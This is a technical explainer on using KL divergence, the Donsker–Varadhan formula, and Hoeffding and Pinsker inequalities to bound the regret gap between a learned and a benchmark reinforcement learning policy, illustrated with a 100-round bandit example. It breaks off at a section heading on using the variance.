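# Bounding the performance gap between two policies with KL divergence

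## Policies, trajectories, regret and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that choose actions one after another and receive a numerical reward after each. A policy is the rule such a system uses to choose its actions. People who train policies often start with a policy whose behaviour they already know, such as that of an earlier version of the system or a human demonstrator, and end with a new one that behaves almost the same way. They then want to know how much worse or better the new policy can do on average.

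Bounding the performance gap requires a measure of how similar the two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When two policies act in the same environment, the KL divergence between their distributions over complete runs bounds the difference in their average total reward, provided the rewards are not too erratic. Below, π is the learned policy and ρ is the benchmark policy it is compared against.

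### Policies and the runs they produce

At each step t, the policy chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The history hₜ contains all actions and percepts before step t. Given a history h, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a. Given a history and an action, the environment ν assigns a probability to each possible next percept. *Exploration Potential* (2016), a paper on how agents should explore unknown environments, uses this setup.

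Many papers also assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next, and their policies depend only on that state. The arguments here do not need that assumption, and they include Markov decision processes as a special case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does not make this assumption either, on the grounds that in general no summary of the past simpler than the history itself is sufficient.

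*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a learning algorithm as a map from histories to probabilities over actions, which is the same as the definition of a policy used here. So π can be a fixed rule or an algorithm that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it has received.

A trajectory τ is the whole record of one run of n steps: a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, and so on up to aₙ, eₙ. Its probability is a product with two factors for each step, one from the policy and one from the environment:

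P(τ | π) = π(a₁ | h₁) ν(e₁ | h₁, a₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ) ν(eₙ | hₙ, aₙ).

These probabilities, taken over all possible trajectories, make up the trajectory distribution of π in ν. For continuous observations or rewards, densities replace probabilities. Lattimore and Szepesvári construct the same product in *Bandit Algorithms* for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each choice has no effect on the options or rewards available later.

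### Return, regret and the regret gap

The return is the total reward along one trajectory, r₁ + … + rₙ. Because the rewards are part of the trajectory, the expected return depends on the policy only through its trajectory distribution. J(π) and J(ρ) denote the expected returns of π and ρ.

Regret compares a policy with the best that anyone could have done. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the difference between a policy's expected return and that of an optimal policy which has access to the true environment. If J° is the optimal expected return over the same n steps, the expected cumulative regret of π is J° − J(π), and that of ρ is J° − J(ρ). The regret gap is the difference between the two:

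[J° − J(π)] − [J° − J(ρ)] = J(ρ) − J(π).

The optimal term cancels, leaving the gap in expected return with its sign reversed. The regret gap is therefore positive when the learned policy does worse than the benchmark.

This cancellation is useful because J° is usually unknown. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) points out that the time needed to assess optimal or near-optimal policies in a complex environment can be arbitrarily large or even infinite. The regret gap doesn't require knowing J°, and it doesn't depend on how the optimum is defined. In problems without a natural end, for example, authors often replace J° with the number of steps times the best achievable long-run average reward, which *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* notes is close to the optimal expected total but not equal to it. The replacement shifts both regrets by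 the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The cancellation does require both policies to face the same environment for the same number of steps, since otherwise their optima could differ.

The regret gap is also a regret in the sense of Lattimore and Szepesvári, who define a learner's regret relative to any chosen policy as the policy's expected total reward minus the learner's. With ρ as the chosen policy, this is J(ρ) − J(π). All of these quantities are averages, so they don't measure how much the reward varies. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe two learners, one of which has a higher mean reward but also a fair chance of earning less than the other's worst result. A cautious user might well prefer the learner with the lower mean.

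The running example is a bandit problem with 100 rounds. In each round, the policy picks either a good arm, which gives a reward of 0, or a bad arm, which gives a reward of −1. The benchmark policy picks the bad arm with probability 0.1 and the learned policy picks it with probability 0.2, independently in each round. The optimal policy always picks the good arm, so its return is 0. The benchmark's expected return is −10 and the learned policy's is −20, so their expected regrets are 10 and 20 and the regret gap is 10.

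### KL divergence and total variation distance

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes x to which P gives positive probability. In words: draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

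Lattimore and Szepesvári, who use the older name relative entropy, derive the formula from message lengths. Suppose two people agree on a code that gives short codewords to outcomes that are common under Q, but the outcomes come from P. Their messages will be longer on average than necessary, and KL(P‖Q) is the average excess, ignoring the rounding of codewords to whole lengths. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. All values here are in nats unless marked otherwise.

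For a single round of the example, the divergence of the learned policy's choice from the benchmark's is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444.

With the roles exchanged it is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) = −0.0693 + 0.1060 = 0.0367.

KL(π‖ρ) and KL(ρ‖π) generally differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. It also does not satisfy the triangle inequality. KL(π‖ρ) weights each outcome by its probability under π, so it is large when π does things that are very rare under ρ. KL(ρ‖π) weights each outcome by its probability under ρ, so it is large when π almost never does something that ρ does regularly.

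KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome that Q rules out, because the ratio then has a zero in its denominator. Suppose that the benchmark never picked the bad arm and the learned policy picked it once in a million rounds. KL(π‖ρ) would be infinite, although the regret gap over 100 rounds would be only 0.0001. An infinite KL divergence therefore means only that this particular measure places no limit on the gap, not that the gap is large. When the set of outcomes is finite, the divergence is infinite only if P allows an outcome that Q excludes. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum can diverge even without such an outcome.

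Another common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1. In a single round of the example it is 0.1, the difference in the probability of picking the bad arm. Over 100 rounds, the event that best separates the two policies is "at least 15 bad picks", which has probability about 0.92 under the learned policy and about 0.07 under the benchmark, so the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is about 0.85. No simple rule gives this distance from the single-round distance. Adding the distances for each round would give 10, which is above the maximum of 1, whereas adding the KL divergences for each round gives the exact KL divergence between the trajectory distributions.

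### The chain rule for trajectories

We write K for KL(π‖ρ), the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions of the two policies. A short calculation removes two difficulties in computing K from its definition: the number of trajectories grows exponentially with n, and the probability of each one depends on an environment that may be unknown.

Start with the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to one trajectory τ. Each probability is a product of policy factors and environment factors. The environment factors ν(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) are the same in the numerator and the denominator, because the history and the action are the same and there is only one environment. They cancel, which leaves

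P(τ | π) / P(τ | ρ) = [π(a₁ | h₁) / ρ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(aₙ | hₙ) / ρ(aₙ | hₙ)].

The logarithm turns this product into a sum over steps of log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ)]. By definition, K is the average of that sum over trajectories from π. Since averaging is linear, K equals the sum of the average log ratios at each step.

Now take one step t and hold the history hₜ fixed. Under π the next action has probabilities π(· | hₜ), so the average of the log ratio at this step, given this history, is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities there. Averaging over the histories that π produces, and adding up the steps, gives the chain rule:

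K = E_π [ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ) ],

where E_π denotes the average over trajectories from π and the sum runs from t = 1 to n.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity for decision processes with a fixed number of steps. Its main case is a conversation between a language model and a user. The user is part of the environment, so the probabilities of the user's replies cancel in the ratio, however hard they are to model. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives the same sum for continuous control with Gaussian noise, where the dynamics and the distribution of the starting state cancel. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines the KL divergence between two policies as this sum instead of deriving it.

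The result also follows from the general chain rule for KL divergence, which Lattimore and Szepesvári set as an exercise. For any sequence of random quantities, the divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of the expected divergences of each quantity given the earlier ones. A trajectory alternates actions and percepts. Both policies receive their percepts from the same conditional distribution, so the percept terms are zero and only the action terms remain. If the environments differed, the percept terms would no longer be zero, and K would include the divergence between the environments. Bandit theory often uses the reverse case, in which one policy runs in two different bandits. The policy factors then cancel, and the divergence is a sum over arms, where each term is the expected number of times the policy picks the arm multiplied by the divergence between that arm's two reward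 distributions.

We can write down the chain rule and use it to estimate K without knowing the environment's dynamics. We run π many times, compute the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at every step, add up the steps of each run and average over the runs. This requires the action probabilities of both policies, which a human demonstrator, for example, cannot supply. The environment still affects K because it helps determine which histories π reaches and how often. A disagreement at a history that π reaches in one run out of a hundred contributes a hundredth of its size to K, and a disagreement at a history that π never reaches contributes nothing.

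A variant of the example illustrates this weighting. The learned policy now matches the benchmark except in the round right after a bad pick, when it picks the bad arm with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The per-round divergence is then 0.0444 after a bad pick and zero otherwise. The learned policy makes an expected 10.99 bad picks in the first 99 rounds, so K is 10.99 × 0.0444, or about 0.49. The regret gap is about 1.1.

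### The example in numbers

In the original example, neither policy depends on the history, so the per-round divergence is 0.0444 in every round and K is 100 times that, or 4.44 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(ρ‖π), is 3.67 nats. An ideal code built for the learned policy would need about 72.2 bits on average to record that policy's 100 choices, and one built for the benchmark would need about 78.6 bits to record the same choices. The difference of 6.4 bits is K converted from nats to bits.

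The table repeats this calculation for other learned policies, keeping the benchmark at 0.1 and varying the learned policy's probability of picking the bad arm.

| Learned policy's probability of the bad arm | K = KL(π‖ρ) | KL(ρ‖π) | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.54 | infinite | −10 |
| 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 3.67 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 51.08 | 36.81 | 40 |

The optimal policy, in the first row, beats the benchmark by 10. Its K is more than twice that of the policy that loses by 10, so you can't tell from a large K alone whether the learned policy is better or worse than the benchmark. The reverse divergence is infinite in the first row because the benchmark sometimes picks an arm that the optimal policy never picks. In the rows below it, K grows much faster than the gap. From the second row to the third, the gap grows tenfold and K about eightyfold. In this example,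 any valid upper bound on the regret gap computed from K = 4.44 must be at least 10.

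## The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects K to the regret gap because it expresses KL divergence through averages of functions, and the return is a function of the trajectory. The definition of KL divergence doesn't show how a limit on K could limit the gap, since it contains a ratio of probabilities and no rewards.

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes, and let f be a function that assigns a number to every outcome. The formula is

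KL(P‖Q) = sup_f { E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp(f)] },

where E_P and E_Q denote averages under P and Q. The symbol sup stands for the supremum, the largest value that the expression in braces reaches or approaches as f runs over all bounded functions. For any single f the expression is at most the divergence, which rearranges to

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

This inequality is informative only if every event that has zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P (absolute continuity), and exp(f) has a finite mean under Q. Otherwise the right-hand side is infinite. The function f may be unbounded, as a return can be. In *Path-Space Information Bounds for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Dynamics*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015) handle this case by cutting f off at a low and a high value, applying the bounded result, and then letting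 the cut-offs go to minus and plus infinity. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities*, Birrell and Rey-Bellet (2018) show that f has a finite mean under P if the divergence is finite and exp(cf) and exp(−cf) both have finite means under Q for some positive c.

Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan worked on large deviations, the study of how fast the probabilities of unusual averages shrink as data accumulate. The probability that m independent draws from Q look like a sample from P falls roughly as exp(−m KL(P‖Q)), so KL divergence sets the rate of decay. They published their work in instalments, so Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, credit the formula to a 1976 theorem, while *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely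 Divisible Location Models* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper.

Physicists know the same relation from the other side, as the Gibbs variational principle:

log E_Q[exp(f)] = sup_P { E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q) }.

Here f and Q stay fixed and P varies, whereas in the Donsker–Varadhan formula P and Q stay fixed and f varies. In statistical mechanics, f is minus the energy of a state divided by the temperature, and the maximizing distribution is the one a system settles into at that temperature.

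### Proof by tilting

The proof introduces a third distribution. Multiply the probability of every outcome under Q by exp(f), then divide by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

Q_f(x) = Q(x) exp(f(x)) / E_Q[exp(f)].

This is the exponentially tilted distribution. It makes outcomes with a high f more likely than they were under Q and outcomes with a low f less likely, while outcomes that were impossible under Q stay impossible. By construction, log [Q_f(x)/Q(x)] equals f(x) − log E_Q[exp(f)].

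Now split the log ratio in the definition of KL(P‖Q) into two parts,

log [P(x)/Q(x)] = log [P(x)/Q_f(x)] + log [Q_f(x)/Q(x)],

and average both sides under P. The result is

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖Q_f) + E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp(f)].

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(P‖Q_f) gives the inequality. Dupuis and colleagues prove the Gibbs principle this way. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) instead derives the inequality from Jensen's inequality for the logarithm. This proof is shorter but does not show how loose the inequality is.

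The tilting proof shows that the slack in the inequality, meaning the right-hand side minus the left, is exactly KL(P‖Q_f). It is zero only when P is the tilted distribution, which happens when f equals log [P(x)/Q(x)] plus any constant. (The constant has no effect, since it raises E_P[f] and log E_Q[exp(f)] equally.) This choice of f shows that the supremum equals the divergence. If the log ratio is unbounded, bounded functions can still get arbitrarily close to the divergence. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models to search in several steps, uses the slack identity to find its target distribution. It rewrites an average value minus a KL term as a constant minus the divergence from a tilted distribution, so the best choice is that tilted distribution.

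### The master inequality

To apply the formula to policies, let P and Q be the trajectory distributions of π and ρ. Let G(τ) be the return along a trajectory τ, and define the shortfall L(τ) = J(ρ) − G(τ), the amount by which that return falls below the benchmark's average. The shortfall has mean zero under ρ and mean J(ρ) − J(π), the regret gap, under π. Centring the cumulative regret instead of the return gives the same L, because the optimal return cancels.

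Set f = λL for a positive number λ, and write

ψ(λ) = log E_ρ[exp(λL)]

for the centred log moment-generating function under the benchmark. Then E_π[f] is λ times the regret gap, so the inequality becomes λ[J(ρ) − J(π)] ≤ K + ψ(λ). Dividing by λ gives the master inequality:

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ [K + ψ(λ)] / λ, for every λ > 0.

*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the same steps to handle an environment whose transition probabilities are uncertain within a KL limit. In that setting, λ multiplies the centred value of the next state.

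The choice of λ is free. A small λ makes K/λ large, and a large λ gives great weight to the benchmark's worst runs through ψ(λ)/λ. The bandit example shows the trade-off. There L is the number of bad picks minus the benchmark's average of 10, and

ψ(λ) = 100 ln(0.9 + 0.1 exp(λ)) − 10λ.

The learned policy, with a probability of 0.2, has K = 4.44.

| λ | ψ(λ) | Upper bound on the regret gap |
|---|---|---|
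| 0.1 | 0.05 | 44.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 11.5 |
| 0.81 | 3.67 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 29.40 | 16.9 |

The best λ is ln 2.25, about 0.81, and it gives a bound of exactly 10, the true regret gap. The bound is tight because the learned policy is a tilted version of the benchmark. Multiplying the probability of a trajectory by 2.25 for every bad pick, then normalising, turns independent picks that are each bad with probability 0.1 into independent picks that are each bad with probability 0.2. The value ψ = 3.67 equals the reverse divergence KL(ρ‖π) found earlier because, for any λ with finite ψ(λ), the centred log moment-generating function is the divergence of the benchmark from its tilted version.

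The best λ is easy to find. Chowdhary and Dupuis used the bound in this optimised form early on, in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011), and proved that the right-hand side has only one local minimum for a quantity bounded from below. Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet showed in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (2020) that the right-hand side is a convex function of 1/λ, so standard numerical methods find the minimum reliably.

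Negative values of λ limit how much better the learned policy can be. The derivation is the same up to the last step, where division by a negative number reverses the inequality. With λ = −s,

J(π) − J(ρ) ≤ [K + ψ(−s)] / s, for every s > 0.

For K = 4.44, the right-hand side in the example has a minimum of about 7.6, at s ≈ 1.49. A policy at this divergence can therefore lose up to 10 against the benchmark but gain at most about 7.6. The benchmark makes only 10 bad picks on average, and removing most of them requires a larger KL divergence than adding the same number.

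### Why only the benchmark's tails matter

The learned policy appears in the master inequality only through K, so the right-hand side has no term for how much that policy's returns vary. This may seem surprising, because occasional catastrophic runs can make a policy's average return very low.

The explanation lies in the price that KL divergence attaches to rare events. Suppose that an event has probability q under the benchmark and p under the learned policy. Whatever else the two policies do, K is at least

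p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to one half requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and for a one-in-a-trillion event the minimum is 13.1 nats. With a fixed K, the learned policy can therefore make a bad outcome common only if that outcome was not too rare under the benchmark. How large the gap can be also depends on how bad the benchmark's runs are at each level of rarity. The function ψ captures this because it averages exp(λL) over those runs, which gives a large shortfall heavy weight even when it is rare. If the shortfalls grow too quickly with their rarity, ψ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ and the inequality does not limit the gap.

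The direction of the divergence matters. If we know KL(ρ‖π) instead of K, we can swap the two policies in the derivation, but the inequality then contains the log moment-generating function of the return under π, the policy we know less about.

ψ is hard to estimate from recorded runs of the benchmark. At λ = 0.81 in the example, more than half of the mean of exp(λL) comes from runs with at least 20 bad picks, which occur about twice in a thousand runs. A sample of a few hundred runs may contain none of them. The estimate of ψ would then be too low, and the computed bound could fall below the true gap. Birrell and Rey-Bellet note that ψ is generally very difficult or impossible to compute exactly. In practice people replace it with a simpler upper bound, such as the one Hoeffding's lemma gives for returns within a known range.

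### The best bound is sharp

For a given K, minimizing the right-hand side of the master inequality over λ gives its best upper bound. If the competitor can be any trajectory distribution, no bound that depends only on K and the distribution of the benchmark's shortfall is tighter.

Let ρ_λ be the benchmark's trajectory distribution ρ tilted by exp(λL), with λ chosen so that KL(ρ_λ‖ρ) = K. By the master inequality, any trajectory distribution P whose divergence from ρ is at most K has mean shortfall at most [K + ψ(λ)]/λ. The inequality is an equality for ρ_λ, so ρ_λ has the largest mean shortfall of any distribution within divergence K of the benchmark.

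For other distributions, the bound at λ exceeds the true gap by KL(π‖ρ_λ)/λ, by the slack identity. The earlier variant of the learned policy, which departs from the benchmark only right after a bad pick, has K = 0.49 and a regret gap of 1.1, whereas the best bound for that K is 3.1. This policy concentrates its divergence from the benchmark in a few rounds. A policy that spread the same total divergence evenly over all rounds would have a regret gap almost three times as large.

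Birrell and Rey-Bellet state that the bound is sharp for K below a threshold, since a suitable tilt may not exist above it. In the bandit example, the threshold is 100 ln 10, about 230 nats. This is the divergence of a policy that always picks the bad arm, which has the largest possible gap, 90. For larger K, the best λ goes to infinity and the bound stays at 90.

### Kullback's inequality and the goal-oriented divergence

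Reading the master inequality in the other direction gives the smallest K that a given gap requires. If the gap is x, then K ≥ λx − ψ(λ) for every λ, and therefore

K ≥ ψ*(x), where ψ*(x) = sup_λ { λx − ψ(λ) }.

This is Kullback's inequality, named after Solomon Kullback. ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. In the theory of large deviations it is the rate function, which determines how quickly the probability of an unusual average falls as the sample grows. In the bandit example ψ*(10) = 4.44, so no policy can have a regret gap of 10 with a divergence below 4.44. The same number limits how often the benchmark does this badly by chance. The probability that it makes at least 20 bad picks in a run is at most exp(−4.44), about 0.012. The actual probability is about 0.002.

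Agrawal and Horel derive the best possible lower bound on a divergence, given how far the mean of some function has shifted. For KL divergence this bound is ψ*, except possibly at the ends of the range of attainable shifts. They also rewrite the Donsker–Varadhan formula to show its connection to the bound. In their version, KL divergence is the largest value, over all functions, of the difference in means minus the centred log moment-generating function. The master inequality maximises only over multiples of the shortfall. Two policies can differ in many ways that don't affect the return, and for such differences K is large while the part that matters for the gap is small.

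Dupuis and colleagues define a "goal-oriented divergence", which takes the quantity of interest into account, as the smallest value of [K + ψ(λ)]/λ over positive λ. Like KL divergence, it is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal. The only other case where it is zero is when the quantity of interest is constant under the benchmark. If the benchmark always earned the same return, every policy with finite K would therefore earn that return too, because such a policy can only produce trajectories that the benchmark can produce.

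The best bound also has a closed form. Let Φ(λ) = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ), where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. The bound is ψ′(λ) at the λ for which Φ(λ) = K. Here Φ(λ) is the divergence of the tilted distribution from the benchmark, and ψ′(λ) is the tilted distribution's mean shortfall. The bound is therefore the mean shortfall when the benchmark is tilted until the divergence reaches K. In the example, Φ(0.81) = 4.44 and ψ′(0.81) = 10.

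### Random environments

The sharpness argument compares π with every distribution over trajectories, including those that no policy can produce. In a random environment, the master inequality still holds for every policy, but the step that claims equality can fail because there may be no policy that produces the tilted distribution.

This is because tilting by exp(λL) usually changes the probabilities of the percepts as well as those of the actions, and a policy can change only the action probabilities. After a given history and action, the tilted distribution multiplies the environment's probability for each percept by a factor proportional to the mean of exp(λL) over the benchmark's possible continuations after that percept. Percepts associated with large shortfalls therefore become more likely. A policy can produce the tilted distribution only if this factor is the same for all percepts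 that can follow, as it is in a deterministic environment. The bandit example is deterministic once the arms are chosen, so a policy can reach its bound of 10.

In a variant of the example, the environment also flips a fair coin after every choice, and heads lowers the return by 1 whichever arm the policy picked. The expected returns fall to −60 and −70. The regret gap is still 10 and K is still 4.44, but the best bound rises to 17.6. The tilted distribution at this divergence raises the probability of a bad pick from 0.1 to only 0.1545, and raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6219. Most of its extra shortfall therefore comes from the coin, which no policy can influence. The largest gap that any policy can reach with K = 4.44 is still 10.

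A proof in *Learning Generative Models with Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same step. It starts with an equality that holds for the best distribution over all trajectories. Restricting the choice to distributions that some policy induces turns the equality into an inequality.

One remedy is to leave the environment's randomness untilted. Chowdhary and Dupuis study systems in which the distributions of some random quantities are known exactly and those of others are uncertain. They average over the known quantities and apply the exponential only to the uncertain ones, which never gives a larger bound and usually gives a smaller one. In the coin example, averaging the shortfall over the coin flips before exponentiating removes the coin's effect, and the bound returns to 10.

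The ordinary average belongs inside the exponential if the known randomness comes after the uncertain choice, and outside the logarithm if it comes before the choice and the choice may depend on it. Actions and percepts alternate in a trajectory, so the calculation starts from λL at the end of the run and works backwards, alternately taking an ordinary mean over each percept and the logarithm of a mean exponential over each action of the benchmark. The result replaces ψ(λ) in the master inequality, and the policy that tilts only its action probabilities attains the new bound. However, this calculation needs the environment's probabilities at every step, which the original inequality did not.

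Birrell and colleagues reduce K instead of ψ. The return often depends on only part of the trajectory, and the inequality still holds if K is replaced by the divergence between the two distributions of that part, which is never larger than K. They call this divergence a goal-oriented relative entropy, which differs from the goal-oriented divergence of Dupuis and colleagues. Their example is the time at which a process first reaches some level. What happens afterwards doesn't affect that time, but over an infinite horizon it usually makes the full divergence infinite.

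In the coin example, one could compare only the distributions of the total return under the two policies. Their divergence is about 1.45 nats, which lowers the bound to just over 10. This has little practical use, because anyone who knew the distribution of the learned policy's returns would already know their mean. The method helps when the part of the trajectory that determines the return has a lower divergence than the whole trajectory, and that divergence can be bounded without measuring the returns. For example, if a task ends early in most runs, differences between the policies after it ends no longer count towards K.

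## From moment-generating functions to a square-root bound

Replacing ψ in the master inequality with any function that lies above it gives a valid but looser bound. The simplest replacement requires only the lowest and highest possible returns, and it gives a bound proportional to the square root of K.

The technique is older than its applications to policies. Statisticians use it to bound the probability that a random quantity X exceeds a value r. If X has mean zero and log moment-generating function ψ, this probability is at most exp(ψ(λ) − λr) for every positive λ. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) notes that this step is named after Herman Chernoff because of a 1952 paper, although its roots go back to a 1927 textbook by Sergei Bernstein. For both tail probabilities and policies, the technique's success depends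 on finding a good upper bound on ψ.

### Hoeffding's lemma

Wassily Hoeffding published the standard upper bound in 1963. If X has mean zero and always lies between a and b, then

log E[exp(λX)] ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8, for every λ.

Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give a short proof based on tilting. Let ψ(λ) be the left-hand side. Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because X has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of X after tilting its distribution by exp(λX). The tilted distribution still lies within [a, b], where no value is further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating this bound twice from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8.

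*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) contains a different proof. The exponential function is convex, so between a and b its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing the curve with this line can only increase the mean of exp(λX), and it gives the moment-generating function of a mean-zero variable that takes only the values a and b. This two-point variable therefore has the largest moment-generating function among all variables with the same mean and range. Its tilted variance is q(1 − q)(b − a)², where q is the tilted probability of b, and this is at most (b − a)²/4.

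The lemma is most accurate when the variable is equally likely to take either extreme value, because its variance is then exactly (b − a)²/4. Rigollet and Hütter point out that the constant cannot be improved for a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When one extreme is rare, like a bad pick under the benchmark in the running example, the variance is smaller and the lemma overestimates ψ.

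### The square-root bound

If the return always lies between a and b, the shortfall L lies in an interval of the same width. Inserting Hoeffding's lemma into the master inequality gives

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ K/λ + λ(b − a)²/8, for every λ > 0.

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(8K)/(b − a), where both terms equal (b − a)√(K/8). Their sum is the square-root bound:

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ (b − a)√(K/2).

The lemma holds for negative λ too, so the same number limits how much the learned policy can gain over the benchmark.

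The best λ depends on K, which we may know only roughly. Using r times the best λ multiplies the bound by (r + 1/r)/2, so a λ that is twice or half the best value makes the bound 25 per cent larger.

Because the bound scales with the square root of K, a small divergence can still allow a sizeable performance gap. A K of 0.01 nats allows a gap of 7 per cent of the range of the return, and halving the bound requires reducing K to a quarter of its value.

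### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(K/2). Mark Pinsker proved a version with a worse constant, and Solomon Kullback, Imre Csiszár and Johannes Kemperman independently found the constant given here. For returns in a known range, Pinsker's inequality is equivalent to the square-root bound.

Pinsker's inequality implies the square-root bound. If the return is rescaled from [a, b] to [0, 1], its mean is the integral, over thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds u. At each threshold, the two policies' probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance, so the rescaled means do too. The gap in the original return is therefore at most (b − a) times the total variation distance and, by Pinsker's inequality, at most (b − a)√(K/2). The square-root bound also implies Pinsker's inequality.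 For a return that is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, the gap is the difference between the event's probabilities under the two policies, so that difference is at most √(K/2). The largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance, which gives Pinsker's inequality.

Some bounds use the largest absolute value of the reward instead of its range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives a bound of M√(2K) for rewards of absolute value at most M. This equals the bound above if the rewards run from −M to M, a range of 2M. If they run from 0 to M, it is twice the bound above. Subtracting M/2 from every reward removes the extra factor of two without changing the performance gap.

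Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's inequality is uninformative for K of 2 nats or more. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved that the distance is also at most √(1 − exp(−K)), which is below 1 for every finite K. In the running example this gives 0.994, compared with a true distance of about 0.85. Even the true distance would only limit the gap to about 85, while the actual gap is 10. Total variation distance measures how well one can tell the policies apart, and converting it into a bound on the gap treats every distinguishable run as if it lowered performance by the full range of 100.

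### Sub-Gaussian returns

Hoeffding's lemma limits ψ by a quadratic in λ, and the derivation works for any quadratic. A variable is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if its centred log moment-generating function is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. If the benchmark's return has this property, the right-hand side of the master inequality is at most K/λ + λσ²/2. The best λ is √(2K)/σ, and the result is

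J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √(2σ²K).

If the return is known to lie between a and b, we can take σ² = (b − a)²/4, which recovers the earlier bound. If the return is normally distributed, ψ(λ) is exactly λ²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance, so the bound is sharp. In this case, a divergence of one nat can move the mean by at most √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations.

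The sub-Gaussian form covers unbounded returns. Mroueh needs this because the learned reward models that score language models' answers are usually unbounded by construction. Variance proxies also add across independent variables, because the log moment-generating function of their sum is the sum of their log moment-generating functions. The total of n independent rewards that each lie between 0 and 1 therefore has a variance proxy of n/4, compared with n²/4 from the range of the total alone. Dependence between rounds can remove this advantage.

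No weaker assumption about the benchmark would give the same bound for every competitor. Mroueh quotes a result from a textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart that a variable's log moment-generating function is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ ≥ 0 if and only if its mean rises by at most √(2σ²K) under every distribution with finite divergence K from the benchmark. If the benchmark's return violates this condition, the bound fails for some distribution over trajectories, though possibly not for one that a policy can produce.

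*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a version of the bound that replaces the quadratic limit on ψ with any function φ that lies above ψ on an interval from 0 to some positive number. The gap is then at most the largest x for which λx − φ(λ) ≤ K for every λ in that interval. This lets us restrict λ to values where ψ is manageable.

*Sharp mean-field analysis of permutation mixtures and permutation-invariant decisions* (2025) uses this freedom for a count with no upper limit. The count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare events in a fixed period, with a random rate between 0 and h. Its log moment-generating function grows faster than any quadratic, so the count is not sub-Gaussian. But the moment-generating function has an exact formula for a fixed rate, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the effect of the rate's variation. Together they keep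 the log moment-generating function below a quadratic in λ for λ between −1 and 1. Choosing the best λ shows that shifting the mean by Δ, where |Δ| ≤ h, requires a divergence of at least Δ²/(4h + 2h²). If the count were the number of accidents in a run of the benchmark, a policy with divergence K could raise the average by at most √((4h + 2h²)K), provided the increase is no more than h.

### Using the variance

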